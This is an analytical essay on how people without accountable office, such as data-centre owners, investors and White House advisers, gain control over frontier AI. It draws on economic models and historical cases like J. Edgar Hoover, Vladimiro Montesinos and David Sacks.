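# Informal and unaccountable positions as routes to controlling frontier AI

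## What it means to control AI without holding office

People who hold no office in government or in an AI company can still share control over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the companies that build them. In May 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre that belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceX. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), the site added more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips to Anthropic's supply when demand for Claude exceeded the company's computing power. Musk holds no post at Anthropic, but he wrote on the social network X that SpaceX could take the computing power back "if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity". The programmer Simon Willison quoted the post in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026)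 and presumed that Musk would decide what counts as harm. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the formal press release contained no such clause. SpaceX may hardly need one, because the lease runs for only 180 days and can then be ended on 90 days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*.

People control AI without holding office when they can shape what frontier AI does but hold no position that voters, a legislature or a board can take away. They mostly gain this power by advising someone in office, supplying money or holding the technical controls. None of these roles is improper in itself, since presidents need advice and AI companies need to rent facilities. But the people in them may not be accountable, meaning they may not have to explain their decisions to someone who can correct, punish or remove them.

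### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explain how a person with no right to decide can end up deciding. They distinguish formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior has the right to choose among several projects, and a subordinate investigates the projects and recommends one. Each may or may not learn what the projects are worth, and their interests only partly overlap.

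In an example with invented numbers, a minister can choose one of four projects or none. One is worth 100 to her, one is worth nothing, and the other two would each lose her 300. She cannot tell them apart without studying them. Her adviser has studied them and prefers one of the two harmless ones, and there is a 60 per cent chance that it is the one worth 100 to her. On average, she would lose 125 by picking at random, get zero by doing nothing, and gain 60 by approving the adviser's proposal. She therefore approves it, so the adviser has made the decision even though she could have refused.

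How often does this happen? Suppose that the minister has a 20 per cent chance of mastering the question herself and the adviser a 90 per cent chance. Whenever she masters it she picks her own project, so her choice prevails 20 per cent of the time. His prevails in 72 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.9), and in the remaining 8 per cent neither of them knows enough and nothing happens. Aghion and Tirole write E for the superior's chance of being informed, e for the subordinate's, B for the value of her best project and α for the degree to which their interests agree. Before she counts the cost of her own time, the superior can expect

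E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B = 20 + 43.2 = 63.2.

If the minister has more work, and her chance of mastering any one question drops to 5 per cent, the adviser's choice prevails 85.5 per cent of the time, but her expected gain falls only from 63.2 to 56.3. A superior in her position has little reason to notice the change, and even less to complain, because she has lost three quarters of her control but only about a ninth of the benefit.

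This result holds only if the adviser's preferred project does the superior no real harm when it differs from hers. If his self-serving choice would leave her 200 worse off, approval is worth 60 minus 80, or −20, and she should refuse. Aghion and Tirole accordingly say that a superior gives way when the subordinate knows much more and their aims are not too far opposed. They also point out that an uninformed superior can sometimes withhold approval until the subordinate produces evidence that rules out the harmful projects. Closer supervision, however, gives the subordinate less reason to find anything out, because she overrules him more often.

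In the model, overload is one of several conditions that shift real authority to subordinates. Urgency is another, since a superior with no time to investigate approves more readily. A subordinate with several superiors can sometimes play them off against each other. A superior may also cultivate a reputation for leaving small matters alone. Governments that deal with frontier AI at least have trouble getting information. The US centre that tests frontier models receives 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. A government that can find out little itself has to rely on what companies and advisers tell it.

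Real authority is hard to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule a subordinate, adjusting for subordinates who never propose what they know will be rejected. They also suggest looking at who benefits from decisions and whom people lobby, since people who want something tend to know whom to ask. British company law recognizes one form of authority without office, the shadow director, who is not a director but whose instructions the directors usually follow.

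The model fits an adviser better than it fits Musk and Colossus. That case is better explained by an older idea, which Aghion and Tirole take from earlier economists, that whoever owns an asset has the right to decide how others use it. SpaceX has formal authority over its own building, and this gives it influence over Anthropic because Anthropic needs the building, not because SpaceX knows more about AI safety.

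### Informal rules, and people nobody can remove

Real authority without a title can become a rule that everyone knows. In *Informal Institutions and Comparative Politics*, the political scientists Gretchen Helmke and Steven Levitsky (2004) argue that scholars who look only at written rules will miss many of the incentives that people in politics respond to. They define an informal institution as a shared and usually unwritten rule that people create, communicate and enforce outside official channels. Enforcement distinguishes such a rule from a habit. People who take off their hats in church are following a rule, because others would object if they didn't, whereas people take off their coats in a restaurant because they are warm. For much of the twentieth century, Mexico's governing elite let the president pick candidates under an unwritten norm known as the *dedazo*, which collapsed quickly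 in the 1990s.

Helmke and Levitsky sort informal institutions by whether the formal rules work and whether people want the results those rules would produce. Where the rules work and people like the results, informal institutions fill gaps, as the courtesies of the US Senate do. Where the rules work but people dislike the results, "accommodating" institutions let people follow the letter of the rules while violating their spirit. For example, Chile's coalition leaders after the Pinochet dictatorship could not change a constitution that gave the president too much power, so they shared power by private arrangement. Where formal rules fail, informal ones may replace them, as when Peruvian villagers organised patrols after the army had left, or may compete with them, as when officials are expected to give relatives jobs that the civil-service code forbids.

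Stable countries tend to have the gap-filling and accommodating sorts. The accommodating sort is therefore the one to look for around frontier AI, in organisations where the formal structure stays the same but people know whom to consult first. The American testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), may be an example. On paper it is an independent division of the Commerce Department, but two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics fear that the White House could soften the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others think the connection could bring it prominence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The request is a rule in Helmke and Levitsky's sense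 only if staff who decline would suffer for it.

An informal position is a role whose influence no law, contract or company rule sets out. An unaccountable position is one whose holder no outside body can in practice question or remove, and it may be entirely formal. Musk's position at SpaceX comes close to being unaccountable. SpaceX took over xAI, which makes the Grok models, in February 2026, so Musk, as its chief executive, also runs a frontier AI developer. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus for its stock-market listing, Class A shares carry one vote each and Class B shares carry ten, and Class B holders also elect a majority of the board. After the listing Musk had 82.4 per cent of all votes, according to SiliconANGLE's *After raising record $75B in IPO, Elon Musk's SpaceX pops 20%* (2026). Under a provision of the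 filing quoted in Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026), only a majority of the Class B votes can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. Musk holds that majority. In a letter described by Fortune (2026), a group of pension funds objected that "as a mathematical matter" he can lose his job only by voting against himself. Dorothy Lund, a law professor at Columbia, told Axios that she had expected a public company to offer some opportunity for accountability and added, "I don't know where it's coming from here."

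SpaceX disclosed all of this before investors paid 75 billion dollars for its shares. Courts and regulators can still question Musk and penalise the company, but neither they nor the other shareholders have an ordinary way to replace him.

An unofficial adviser, by contrast, may have more sway over a president's AI policy than any cabinet secretary, but the president can end that influence in a day by not returning his calls. Titles do not always protect people either. The government hired a director for the American testing centre in April 2026 and fired him within days. Perhaps the most awkward combination is a person with no title whom an organisation cannot do without, such as the owner of the data centre it rents. The organisation cannot dismiss the owner, and it can leave only if another data centre has room.

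### What there is to control

"Controlling AI" can mean different things, depending on which part of the business a person controls. The table lists eight levers of control and who normally holds them.

| Lever | What the holder can affect | Who normally holds it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money | Whether a company can afford its next model | Investors, lenders and large customers; the company's executives and board decide how to spend it |
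| Computing power | How large a model a company can train, and how many people it can serve | Data-centre owners, cloud companies and chip makers, under contract |
| Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model | Who can run the model, since anyone with a copy can | The developer's security and infrastructure staff; everyone, if the developer publishes them |
| Training choices | What the model can do, and what it tends to favour or refuse | Research leaders and executives |
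| System prompts, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before any user writes to it | How the model behaves in one product | The developer's product staff, or a customer who builds on the model |
| Release decisions | Whether and when a model reaches the public | The chief executive, sometimes with a board or safety committee |
| Access | Who may use a model, and on what terms | The developer's executives |
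| Government permission | Whether a release, sale or export can go ahead | Ministers and senior officials |

These levers differ in how quickly they work and how easily their effects can be reversed. One employee with the right permissions can change a system prompt in minutes, and a colleague can change it back, but nobody can recall weights once a copy is out. Money works more slowly, and tends to operate through what executives expect their backers to accept. At the current scale, its influence also overlaps with that of computing power, because a company with very large computing commitments needs both its investors and its suppliers. Anthropic pays SpaceX 1.25 billion dollars a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up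 to 517 billion dollars in the eleven months to August 2026.

A company that normally controls access to its own model can find others influencing its decisions. In April 2026 Anthropic decided to keep its Mythos model from the public, because it thought hackers could exploit the model, and chose which organisations would get it. When the company planned to widen the group to 120, the White House objected, according to press reports summarised in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The plan would have added about 70 companies, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which attributed the account of the objection to an unnamed official. Anthropic declined to comment. The government's involvement became more official in June, when the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, approved the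 return of some access to a later model, Mythos 5, in a letter to Anthropic that Fortune (2026) quoted. A company that wants the government's goodwill has reason to heed a private objection as well as a cabinet secretary's letter, even though the objection may not identify who made the decision.

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that different parties hold the ability to build frontier AI, the ability to check it and the authority to halt it, and that outside evaluators can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything. They count someone as having control only if that person can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene while it still matters, and will be held accountable for failing to do so. That standard works well for a safety officer but is too narrow for the people considered here, many of whom can steer what a model's makers do even though they cannot halt the model.

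### The ordinary checks and the ways around them

People in office face several checks. Voters can remove a president or legislator at an election. For many appointed posts, a legislature must confirm the nominee, as the US Senate does for cabinet secretaries. Term limits require even popular officeholders to leave on a fixed date. In a company, shareholders elect a board that hires and can dismiss the chief executive.

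All of these checks apply to people with formal titles. The Senate can reject a nominee for commerce secretary, but it has no vote on whose advice the secretary takes. Even for people with titles, the checks are weaker in practice. Shareholders have limited control over directors, as Aghion and Tirole observe, and directors may in turn defer to top executives. A director who gets involved only once the board papers arrive will usually have to approve the annual report as it stands.

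Reversing a decision also takes money and causes disruption. Suppose a board would lose 50 by undoing an executive's decision. A sensible board would leave alone a decision that loses 30 and reverse one that loses 80. Aghion and Tirole see impeachment and corporate takeovers as similarly expensive ways to take back delegated power. People whose decisions do less harm than reversing them would can therefore exercise a lot of power unchecked.

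Advisers get around the checks by influencing what the office-holder knows and by having the office-holder's trust. For eight months Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, coordinated the departments and agencies that dealt with AI, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*. Her post was formal and well known, but a president can appoint and dismiss a chief of staff without a Senate vote, so an adviser of this kind has to satisfy only the president.

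Funders have influence because the company needs their money. A company can ignore an investor's opinion more easily than his departure, so executives may consider what he wants even if he has no board seat. Rosenbacke and colleagues go further and argue that the investors behind the laboratories are betting on speed and so will not let the laboratories slow down. That probably overstates how united investors are, since some of them would lose badly from an accident. Still, executives who have promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars cannot risk frightening the people who supply it.

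A technical gatekeeper is someone whose access to a system lets them change, allow or stop what it does. Examples include the owner of a data centre and an engineer who can edit a system prompt. To overrule a gatekeeper, a superior has to discover what happened and find someone else who knows how to undo it. One person can have more than one route to control. Musk is a gatekeeper for Anthropic and, through his votes in SpaceX, the controlling owner of one of its competitors.

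### Five questions for every case

The cases involve everything from police files to satellite terminals, and the people in them had little in common. Asking the same five questions about each case makes it possible to compare them.

1. What lever did the person hold? The answer should name something specific, such as a budget, a password or a place in the president's diary. "Influence" is too vague to test.

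2. Who could remove them? The formal answer and the practical one may differ. A board with every right to dismiss a founder may find that it cannot afford to.

3. Who knew? SpaceX printed Musk's voting power in a public filing, whereas the request to the American testing centre's staff came to light through two people who would not give their names. This question also bears on how far to trust the evidence, because a filing or a court finding supports a firmer conclusion than an anonymous account.

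4. Whose cooperation did they need? Even a person with a switch may depend on staff to operate it, and staff can refuse, delay or talk to reporters. That dependence could shrink if leaders are able to replace staff with obedient AI systems, the danger at the centre of Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025).

5. How did it end? Some people lose such power when a patron tires of them or a rival exposes them, and others keep it until they die. Where somebody did take it away, the way they managed it is usually the best evidence of what the power had rested on.

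## Two security chiefs: J. Edgar Hoover and Vladimiro Montesinos

J. Edgar Hoover directed the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which investigates federal crimes and gathers intelligence inside the United States, from May 1924 until his death in May 1972. He served under eight presidents. Vladimiro Montesinos ran Peru's intelligence service in the 1990s, although formally he only advised President Alberto Fujimori, and he lost his power soon after a single videotape aired in September 2000. Both cases predate modern AI, but the evidence about them is unusually good because Senate investigators read the FBI's files after Hoover's death and Montesinos filmed himself paying bribes.

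### What Hoover did with his files

When Hoover got the job, the attorney general chose the FBI's director without a Senate vote, and no law limited how long a director could serve, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FBI Director Nominations, 1973-2017* (2018). Congress also paid little attention to the bureau's intelligence work, which the executive branch had set up in 1936. The Senate's Church Committee, led by Senator Frank Church, carried out the first substantial inquiry in 1975, according to its *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976).

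By then the FBI had more than 480,000 headquarters files on suspected "subversion". In the twenty years to 1975 it conducted 740,000 investigations of "subversive matters", about a hundred a day, according to the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans*. Its targets included conservative Christian groups, the women's liberation movement and opponents of the Vietnam War.

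Presidents of both parties found these files useful. The Church Committee's *Political Abuse of Intelligence Information* reports that as early as 1940, Franklin Roosevelt asked the FBI to file the names of people who had sent him critical telegrams. In the last days of the 1964 campaign, an aide to Lyndon Johnson asked for "name checks" on everyone who worked in the Senate office of Barry Goldwater, Johnson's Republican opponent. A name check was a search of existing files with no new investigation, so decades-old rumours could reach the White House unverified.

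Hoover also sent presidents' aides material they had not asked for, such as the advance text of a union leader's speech. Francis Biddle, Hoover's superior as attorney general in the 1940s, admitted in his autobiography that he had enjoyed Hoover's gossip about other cabinet members. But Biddle came to think the FBI could not safely keep its "virtual freedom from control", a warning the Church Committee heard at a hearing in 1975. The committee found no party bias in Hoover's favours, which strengthened the bureau whichever party held the White House.

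Some of these favours gave a president something to hide. Johnson's aide Marvin Watson asked the FBI to address its replies to a more junior staff member, so that nobody would suspect the president's interest. Another request concerned officials who had helped to investigate a former Johnson aide, and Watson said Johnson wanted no record of it. Cartha DeLoach, the bureau's liaison with the White House, made a record anyway, because he thought any White House instruction should be on file. The FBI then had written proof of a request Johnson had wanted to conceal.

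The bureau's field offices summarised whatever they held on every newly elected governor and member of Congress. Thomas Bishop, who had run the division that kept the summaries, testified that it used them for "congressional liaison", which included "selling" hostile members on "liking the FBI". Members widely believed the bureau had information on each of them. Congressman Andrew Young told the committee that new members heard at orientation that seven agencies kept files on their private lives. In 1971 Hale Boggs, the Democratic leader in the House, said fear of surveillance could restrict a politician as effectively as surveillance itself.

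Some historians doubt that Hoover turned this knowledge into explicit threats, and the committee's account of the congressional files includes no message in which he offered silence in return for a vote. Some of his letters are ambiguous. In one, he told Robert Kennedy, then attorney general, that a group planned to publish allegations about the private life of Kennedy's brother, the president. The warning was useful, but it also showed Kennedy what Hoover knew. But Hoover sometimes gave way to presidents, which he would have had less need to do if he had a firm hold over them. In 1968 Johnson wanted the telephone records of Spiro Agnew, the Republican candidate for vice-president. Hoover at first told DeLoach to stand his ground, but ordered the check the next day.

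A threat may leave no written record, and Hoover kept some files marked "Official and Confidential" in his own office. In 1975 FBI inspectors investigated what had happened to the files from that office, and the bureau sent the results to the Church Committee. But Hoover may seldom have needed to threaten anyone, because he was useful enough that presidents had reason to keep him, and legislators stayed quiet because of what they imagined was in the files.

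The bureau treated critics outside government more roughly. After a civic group in Knoxville accused it of racial discrimination in 1960, the bureau searched its files on the group's directors and sent the attorney general derogatory allegations, some more than twenty years old. When a reporter wrote critical stories, an FBI official gave other journalists damaging personal information about him.

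The FBI went further in its covert programmes, known as COINTELPRO, whose purposes included maintaining the existing social and political order, according to the Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976). Agents planted news stories and wrote anonymous letters. They targeted two students for defending the use of a four-letter word. In a separate case in Texas, the FBI sent a letter, supposedly from an angry parent, to a state senator and the chairman of the University of Texas's governing board, to turn the university against administrators whom the bureau thought too permissive. It also inspired a documentary about the Nation of Islam, a Black Muslim organisation, that reached 200,000 people. The bureau wanted the public to think the organisation was violent, although it knew that this was untrue of the organisation as a whole. The FBI gave material to journalists on condition that they kept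 its part secret, so victims could hardly complain. Hoover could therefore influence public opinion, which elected politicians had to answer to, as well as the politicians themselves.

### The ten-year term

Congress first changed how FBI directors are appointed. A 1968 law required the president to appoint them with the Senate's consent, starting with Hoover's successor. The first nominee was L. Patrick Gray, whom Richard Nixon had made acting director after Hoover's death. Gray had destroyed documents and given the White House daily briefings on the FBI's investigation of Watergate, the scandal that brought Nixon down. Senators questioned his independence, and Nixon withdrew the nomination in April 1973.

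In 1976 Congress limited FBI directors to a single term of ten years. *The Position of FBI Director*, the bureau's account of the post, describes the limit as a reaction to Hoover's 48 years. *Why Did Congress Set a Ten-Year Term for the FBI Director?* (Kent, Hennessey and Kahn, 2017) shows from the records of the debate that senators were also thinking of Nixon. Senator Robert Byrd wanted to prevent directors from building a personal "empire" and presidents from using the bureau for political work. A ten-year term is longer than two presidential terms, so a director need not change with the president. Directors also have no reason to seek favour to get a second term, because they cannot have one.

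The law left the president free to dismiss the director at any time. The Senate committee behind it thought a stricter rule would probably be unconstitutional, and relied instead on the Senate's vote on the next director. The committee would accept a dismissal if a director had long refused to cooperate with the government's law-enforcement policies, but not merely because a new president wanted "his own man".

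Six directors have come and gone since then, and only Robert Mueller stayed for ten years.

| Director | In post | How the appointment ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| William Webster | 1978–1987 | He moved to the CIA |
| William Sessions | 1987–1993 | Bill Clinton dismissed him |
| Louis Freeh | 1993–2001 | He resigned |
| Robert Mueller | 2001–2013 | He completed his term and a two-year extension |
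| James Comey | 2013–2017 | Donald Trump dismissed him |
| Christopher Wray | 2017–2025 | He left before his ten years were up |

Mueller's extension shows how firm the upper limit is. In 2011 Barack Obama wanted him to stay for two more years, so Congress passed a special law, and the Senate confirmed Mueller 100–0 the day after Obama signed it. Even a popular director can therefore outlast the limit only if both chambers and the president agree in public.

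The lower limit has been much weaker. Clinton dismissed Sessions after a Justice Department investigation found that he had misused FBI resources for personal gain. One senator called the reasons vague, but the Senate confirmed Freeh 18 days after the dismissal. Trump's dismissal of Comey was more serious because the FBI was investigating Russian interference in the election that Trump had won. Kent and colleagues consider the Justice Department's stated reasons a pretext and note that Trump himself said he had the Russia investigation in mind. They also think Comey deserved criticism for his handling of an earlier investigation into Hillary Clinton's emails. The Senate confirmed Wray by 92 votes to 5 within three months, so Trump faced no penalty in the Senate for creating the vacancy.

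Wray's term would have run until August 2027, but Kash Patel became director in 2025, the year Trump returned to office. Fox News' *Kash Patel* (2026) describes him as a longtime ally of the president. Patel still has to answer to Congress. Senators questioned him for five hours in September 2026, and he declined to tell them whether FBI agents would be at polling places that autumn, according to Murray's *Patel won’t say whether FBI agents will be at the polls* (2026). The campaign group Justice Connection alleges in *FBI Director Continues to Mislead Congress About Trump Prosecution Firings* that he dismissed staff because they had investigated Trump, and that he misled senators about the dismissals. In late November Patel was still in charge, and his deputy planned to retire in December, according to International Business Times' *FBI's No. 2 Official Plans December Exit* (2026).

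The term limit protects fairly well against another Hoover but hardly at all against a president. The law stops a director from serving beyond the limit, but only an expectation stops a president from dismissing one sooner, and that expectation depends on senators' willingness to reject a successor. They have never rejected one after a dismissal. Byrd had raised the possibility of making the FBI an independent agency, whose head a president could dismiss only for good cause. That option now looks closed. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned the 1935 precedent that had protected the heads of such agencies, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Many of the abuses under Hoover began when a White House aide asked for a favour, and a term limit would not have stopped those. A director who can be dismissed at any time may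 find such a request harder to refuse than Hoover did.

### Montesinos's contracts and tapes

Fujimori was a political novice when he won Peru's presidency in 1990, during hyperinflation and a Maoist insurgency. The army had dishonourably discharged Montesinos, a former officer, on charges of selling secrets to the United States, and he had then worked as a lawyer for Colombian drug dealers. He still had friends in the army, while Fujimori had no party or social base of his own. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) describes Montesinos as both the president's adviser and the head of the intelligence service. A Peruvian court later convicted him of "usurpation of authority", meaning that he used official powers he did not have.

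Peru kept its elections, courts and private television channels, but Montesinos bribed the people who ran them. He made these people sign contracts and receipts, and he had many of the meetings filmed. McMillan and Zoido used receipts, transcripts of 66 meetings, congressional hearings and their own interviews. Their evidence mostly covers 1998 to 2000, when Montesinos was working to get Fujimori a third term. Participants had reason to lie afterwards, so the two researchers compared several sources wherever they could.

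Montesinos recorded his own crimes partly because he needed to keep track of who had received what in a network of more than 1,600 people. The tapes also proved that others in the network were guilty, so he could threaten anyone who turned on him, although he could not carry out the threat without exposing himself. And because the tapes could ruin Fujimori, the president could not safely dismiss Montesinos.

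Part of the money came from the intelligence service's secret budget, which grew more than fiftyfold in ten years. By 2000 Montesinos could spend about $1.1 million of it a month without justifying it. The interior ministry and the armed forces gave him about $750,000 more a month, and he also took money from state contracts and illegal businesses. McMillan and Zoido estimate his payments as follows.

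| Who received the bribes | Usual monthly payment | Monthly total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Senior judges | 5,000 to 10,000 dollars | About 250,000 dollars for all judges |
| Politicians | 5,000 to 20,000 dollars | Under 300,000 dollars for a majority in Congress |
| The three largest private television channels | 500,000 to 1.5 million dollars | More than 3 million dollars for all channels |

The total for judges is a guess because the records are incomplete. Even so, about 85 per cent of the combined sum went to television, and the largest channel alone received five times as much as all the opposition politicians.

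Each recipient promised something specific. Congressman Mario González Inga signed a pledge to leave his party, join Fujimori's and take instructions from the bearer of the document. A tabloid received 3,000 to 4,000 dollars for each front-page headline. Channel 2's contract gave Montesinos, identified only as "the Contractor", the right to review the news each day before it aired. The channel could not air anything about candidates or politics without his written approval.

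No court would have enforced such contracts, so Montesinos made it costly to break them. He usually paid by the month, and anyone who cheated would lose all later payments. Each month, Channel 2 also had to give him a letter of credit for half a million dollars, which he would destroy once the channel had done its part. If he paid late, he owed a penalty of 1 per cent a day.

On the tapes, Montesinos told a television executive that he gained nothing from his work and did it as a service to the nation. Investigators later traced more than $200 million to his foreign bank accounts. Fujimori said Montesinos had supplied him with information and nobody imagined he was working for himself. McMillan and Zoido find that implausible.

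### Why television cost most

McMillan and Zoido think the television owners' bargaining position affected the size of their bribes more than their finances did. The owners were richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars would not have impressed them, but their channels were deep in debt, which should have made them cheaper to buy. In Congress, Fujimori's party had won 51 of the 120 seats in 2000 and needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos could look for them among 69 opposition members, and if one asked too much he could try another. He bought twelve, two more than he needed, so that no single defector could demand a higher price, and paid five others to inform on their own parties. On the Supreme Court he needed three of the five judges.

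With television, Montesinos had to bribe the owner of every widely watched channel, because any channel he left out could broadcast a story that brought him down. Each owner could therefore hold out for a large share of what control of television was worth to Montesinos.

The other reason is that judges and politicians depended on publicity. An honest judge who discovered a bribe needed some way to tell the public, and a citizen would take to the streets only if he expected many others to come too. Television told everyone at once, and everyone knew that the others had seen it. McMillan and Zoido write the value of control to Montesinos as V(M, J). M is 1 if he controls the media and 0 if he does not, and J does the same for the judges. They argue that

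V(1, 1) > V(1, 0) > 0, while V(0, 1) = 0.

The media were worth something to Montesinos on their own, and judges added to that, but judges were worth nothing to him without the media. Suppose that controlling both was worth 100 and controlling the media alone was worth 60. Judges would then add 40 if he already had the media, but the media would add the full 100 if he already had the judges, so a sensible buyer would pay more for the media.

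The government could use force instead of bribery, but that risked a public backlash. In 1997 Channel 2, whose main owner was the Israeli-born Baruch Ivcher, reported that Montesinos's income far exceeded his salary. The government took away Ivcher's Peruvian citizenship, so he could not legally own a channel, and a compliant judge gave control to the minority shareholders. Ivcher later said he had refused a bribe of $19 million. The affair led to demonstrations in Lima and a protest resolution from the US House of Representatives.

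The bribes reflect only what Montesinos thought he had to fear, and he made one large mistake in paying nothing to Channel N, a small cable station with tens of thousands of subscribers. It belonged to *El Comercio*, a financially sound newspaper that one family had controlled since 1898. Its owners might have refused him anyway, but Montesinos said on tape that he did not care about a newspaper with a print run of 80,000 when Channel 4 reached two million people.

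### September 2000

Matilde Pinchi Pinchi, Montesinos's bookkeeper and mistress, took a tape from his office. It showed him paying 15,000 dollars to Alberto Kouri, an opposition congressman, to change sides. Two other opposition congressmen obtained the tape, and one, Fernando Olivera, played it at a press conference in a Lima hotel on 14 September. Montesinos ordered the television owners to play the story down and warned them they would fall with him.

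Channel N showed the tape repeatedly. Activists put up large screens in the streets for people who did not subscribe, and Kouri went on television to say that the money was a personal loan. The channels on Montesinos's payroll then began to show the tape too, perhaps because so many people had already seen it that ignoring it would have looked absurd. When Fujimori threatened to dismiss him, Montesinos replied that he could "set the prairie on fire", referring to his tapes, but the government still collapsed.

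One independent broadcaster was not enough by itself. Economic growth had slowed to 1.2 per cent a year, and many Peruvians thought that Fujimori had rigged the election in May. In Ukraine the same year, an opposition politician released secret recordings of President Leonid Kuchma ordering officials to harass opponents and manipulate votes. Thousands of people protested, but Kuchma waited them out and stayed in office. Peruvians had watched a man count out the money, whereas the Ukrainian evidence was only audio, and people learned of it mainly through the internet because Kuchma controlled newspapers and television.

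### The five questions for both men

Hoover relied on information and on the FBI's power to investigate almost anyone. Montesinos also had information, from tapped telephones and from hidden cameras that fed 25 screens on his office wall, but he relied more on cash and on his control of military promotions.

A superior could legally have removed either man at any time. But no attorney general or president removed Hoover, who was useful to most of them and knew what they had asked of him. Fujimori did not threaten to dismiss Montesinos until the Kouri tape had aired, when it was too late for Fujimori to save himself.

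Many people knew part of what Hoover and Montesinos were doing. Each president knew what he had asked of Hoover, and many members of Congress suspected that the FBI had files on them, but nobody outside the FBI pieced together the full extent of his activities until 1975. In Peru, retired generals warned American intelligence officers during Fujimori's first year that the intelligence service was in effect running the state. The CIA's station chief in Lima nevertheless wrote to Montesinos in 1998 to express "admiration" for his leadership. Independent newspapers printed accusations against Montesinos, but he denied them and his tabloids attacked the journalists, so readers found it hard to tell who was right.

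Both men needed many helpers. Hoover's staff sometimes disobeyed him in small matters, such as his orders to shun unfriendly newspapers. DeLoach testified that if they had followed every such order, they would have had hardly any papers left to work with. But they rarely resisted a president. Bishop said that even a law against giving out files would not have made "a bit of difference" if the president or the attorney general had asked for them. Montesinos chose his helpers more carefully. By 2000 his appointees held all 17 top military posts, and 13 of them had been his classmates at the military academy, but his bookkeeper still turned against him.

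Hoover kept his power until he died, and Congress did not limit the director's term until four years later. Much of that power must have been personal, since his successor, Gray, took over the same bureau and the same files and lasted less than a year. Montesinos's power rested on keeping people from seeing what many already suspected, and he lost it while he still had the money, the generals and most of the tapes. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax, and police arrested Montesinos in Venezuela.

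## White House advisers and AI policy, 2025 to 2026

The Senate has no vote on most White House staff, though it has voted on every new FBI director since Hoover's death. A 1978 law lets the president hire staff for the White House Office without following the usual rules on government appointments and pay, and give them whatever official duties he chooses. The chief of staff, the national security adviser and the president's senior advisers are all hired this way.

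### Posts without a Senate vote

The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the Senate's consent for the government's senior officers. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that anyone who exercises "significant authority" under federal law counts as an officer. Someone who only gives advice is not an officer, no matter how often the president follows it. American AI policy in 2025 and 2026 involved both officers and people who only gave advice.

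| Post | Holder | Does the Senate vote? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency | David Sacks, until March 2026 | No |
| White House chief of staff | Susie Wiles, then Stephen Miller from 9 November 2026 | No |
| Senior director on the National Security Council staff | David Feith, until April 2025 | No |
| Director of the federal AI testing centre | Chris Fall, from April to July 2026 | No |
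| National cyber director | Sean Cairncross, until November 2026 | Yes |
| Commerce secretary | Howard Lutnick | Yes |
| Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence | General Timothy Haugh, until April 2025 | Yes |

The president can remove everyone in the table, whether or not the Senate confirmed them. Nominees who need Senate confirmation must answer questions in public before they start, and senators usually ask them to promise to come back and testify. Presidents of both parties have claimed that their closest White House advisers do not have to testify.

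Some advisers are also special government employees, a category that Congress created in 1962 so the government could use outside experts without making them give up their careers. The government must expect such a person to work no more than 130 days in any 365-day period, with or without pay. A year has about 260 weekdays, so someone can work half-time for the government indefinitely and stay within the limit. Officials estimate the number of days at the time of appointment, and the job does not end automatically if the person works a 131st day.

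Special government employees can keep a private job and its salary, and many file their financial disclosures confidentially. But the main criminal law on conflicts of interest still bars them from taking a substantial part in a "particular matter" that affects their own finances, such as a contract or a rule aimed at one industry. Broad policy that affects many industries often doesn't count as a particular matter. The official who appointed them can also waive the ban in writing, after deciding that the financial interest is too small to be likely to affect their work. In the White House, the people who want an adviser's help therefore also decide whether his investments are a conflict.

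### David Sacks

Sacks is a technology investor and a partner at Craft Ventures, the firm he co-founded in 2017. Trump chose him in December 2024 as his "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, and he served as a special government employee. Trump's executive orders named him among the officials who would write a national AI plan and draft legislation. He could not issue regulations or export licences, because those powers belong to departments such as Commerce. But Nandita Bose of Reuters wrote in March 2026 that he had "presided over" a loosening of limits on shipping AI chips to China. Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, another adviser from Silicon Valley, were key architects of the administration's AI agenda, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

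Sacks received two conflict-of-interest waivers in 2025, first for cryptocurrency and later for AI. According to the first, which the White House counsel signed in March, Sacks and his firm had sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency-related investments, at least $85 million of which was attributable to Sacks. The waivers let him keep some other holdings while working on policy that could affect them.

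In November 2025 the *New York Times* reported, based on his financial disclosures, that David Sacks still had 708 technology investments. It counted 449 of them as stakes in companies with ties to AI that his policies could help directly or indirectly. The filings did not show what the remaining stakes were worth, or when he had sold the others. Sacks called the article a "nothing burger" and accused the paper of moving to a new allegation each time he disproved one. His spokeswoman said that he had followed the rules for special government employees, that the government's ethics office had told him which kinds of AI investment to sell, and that the job had cost him money.

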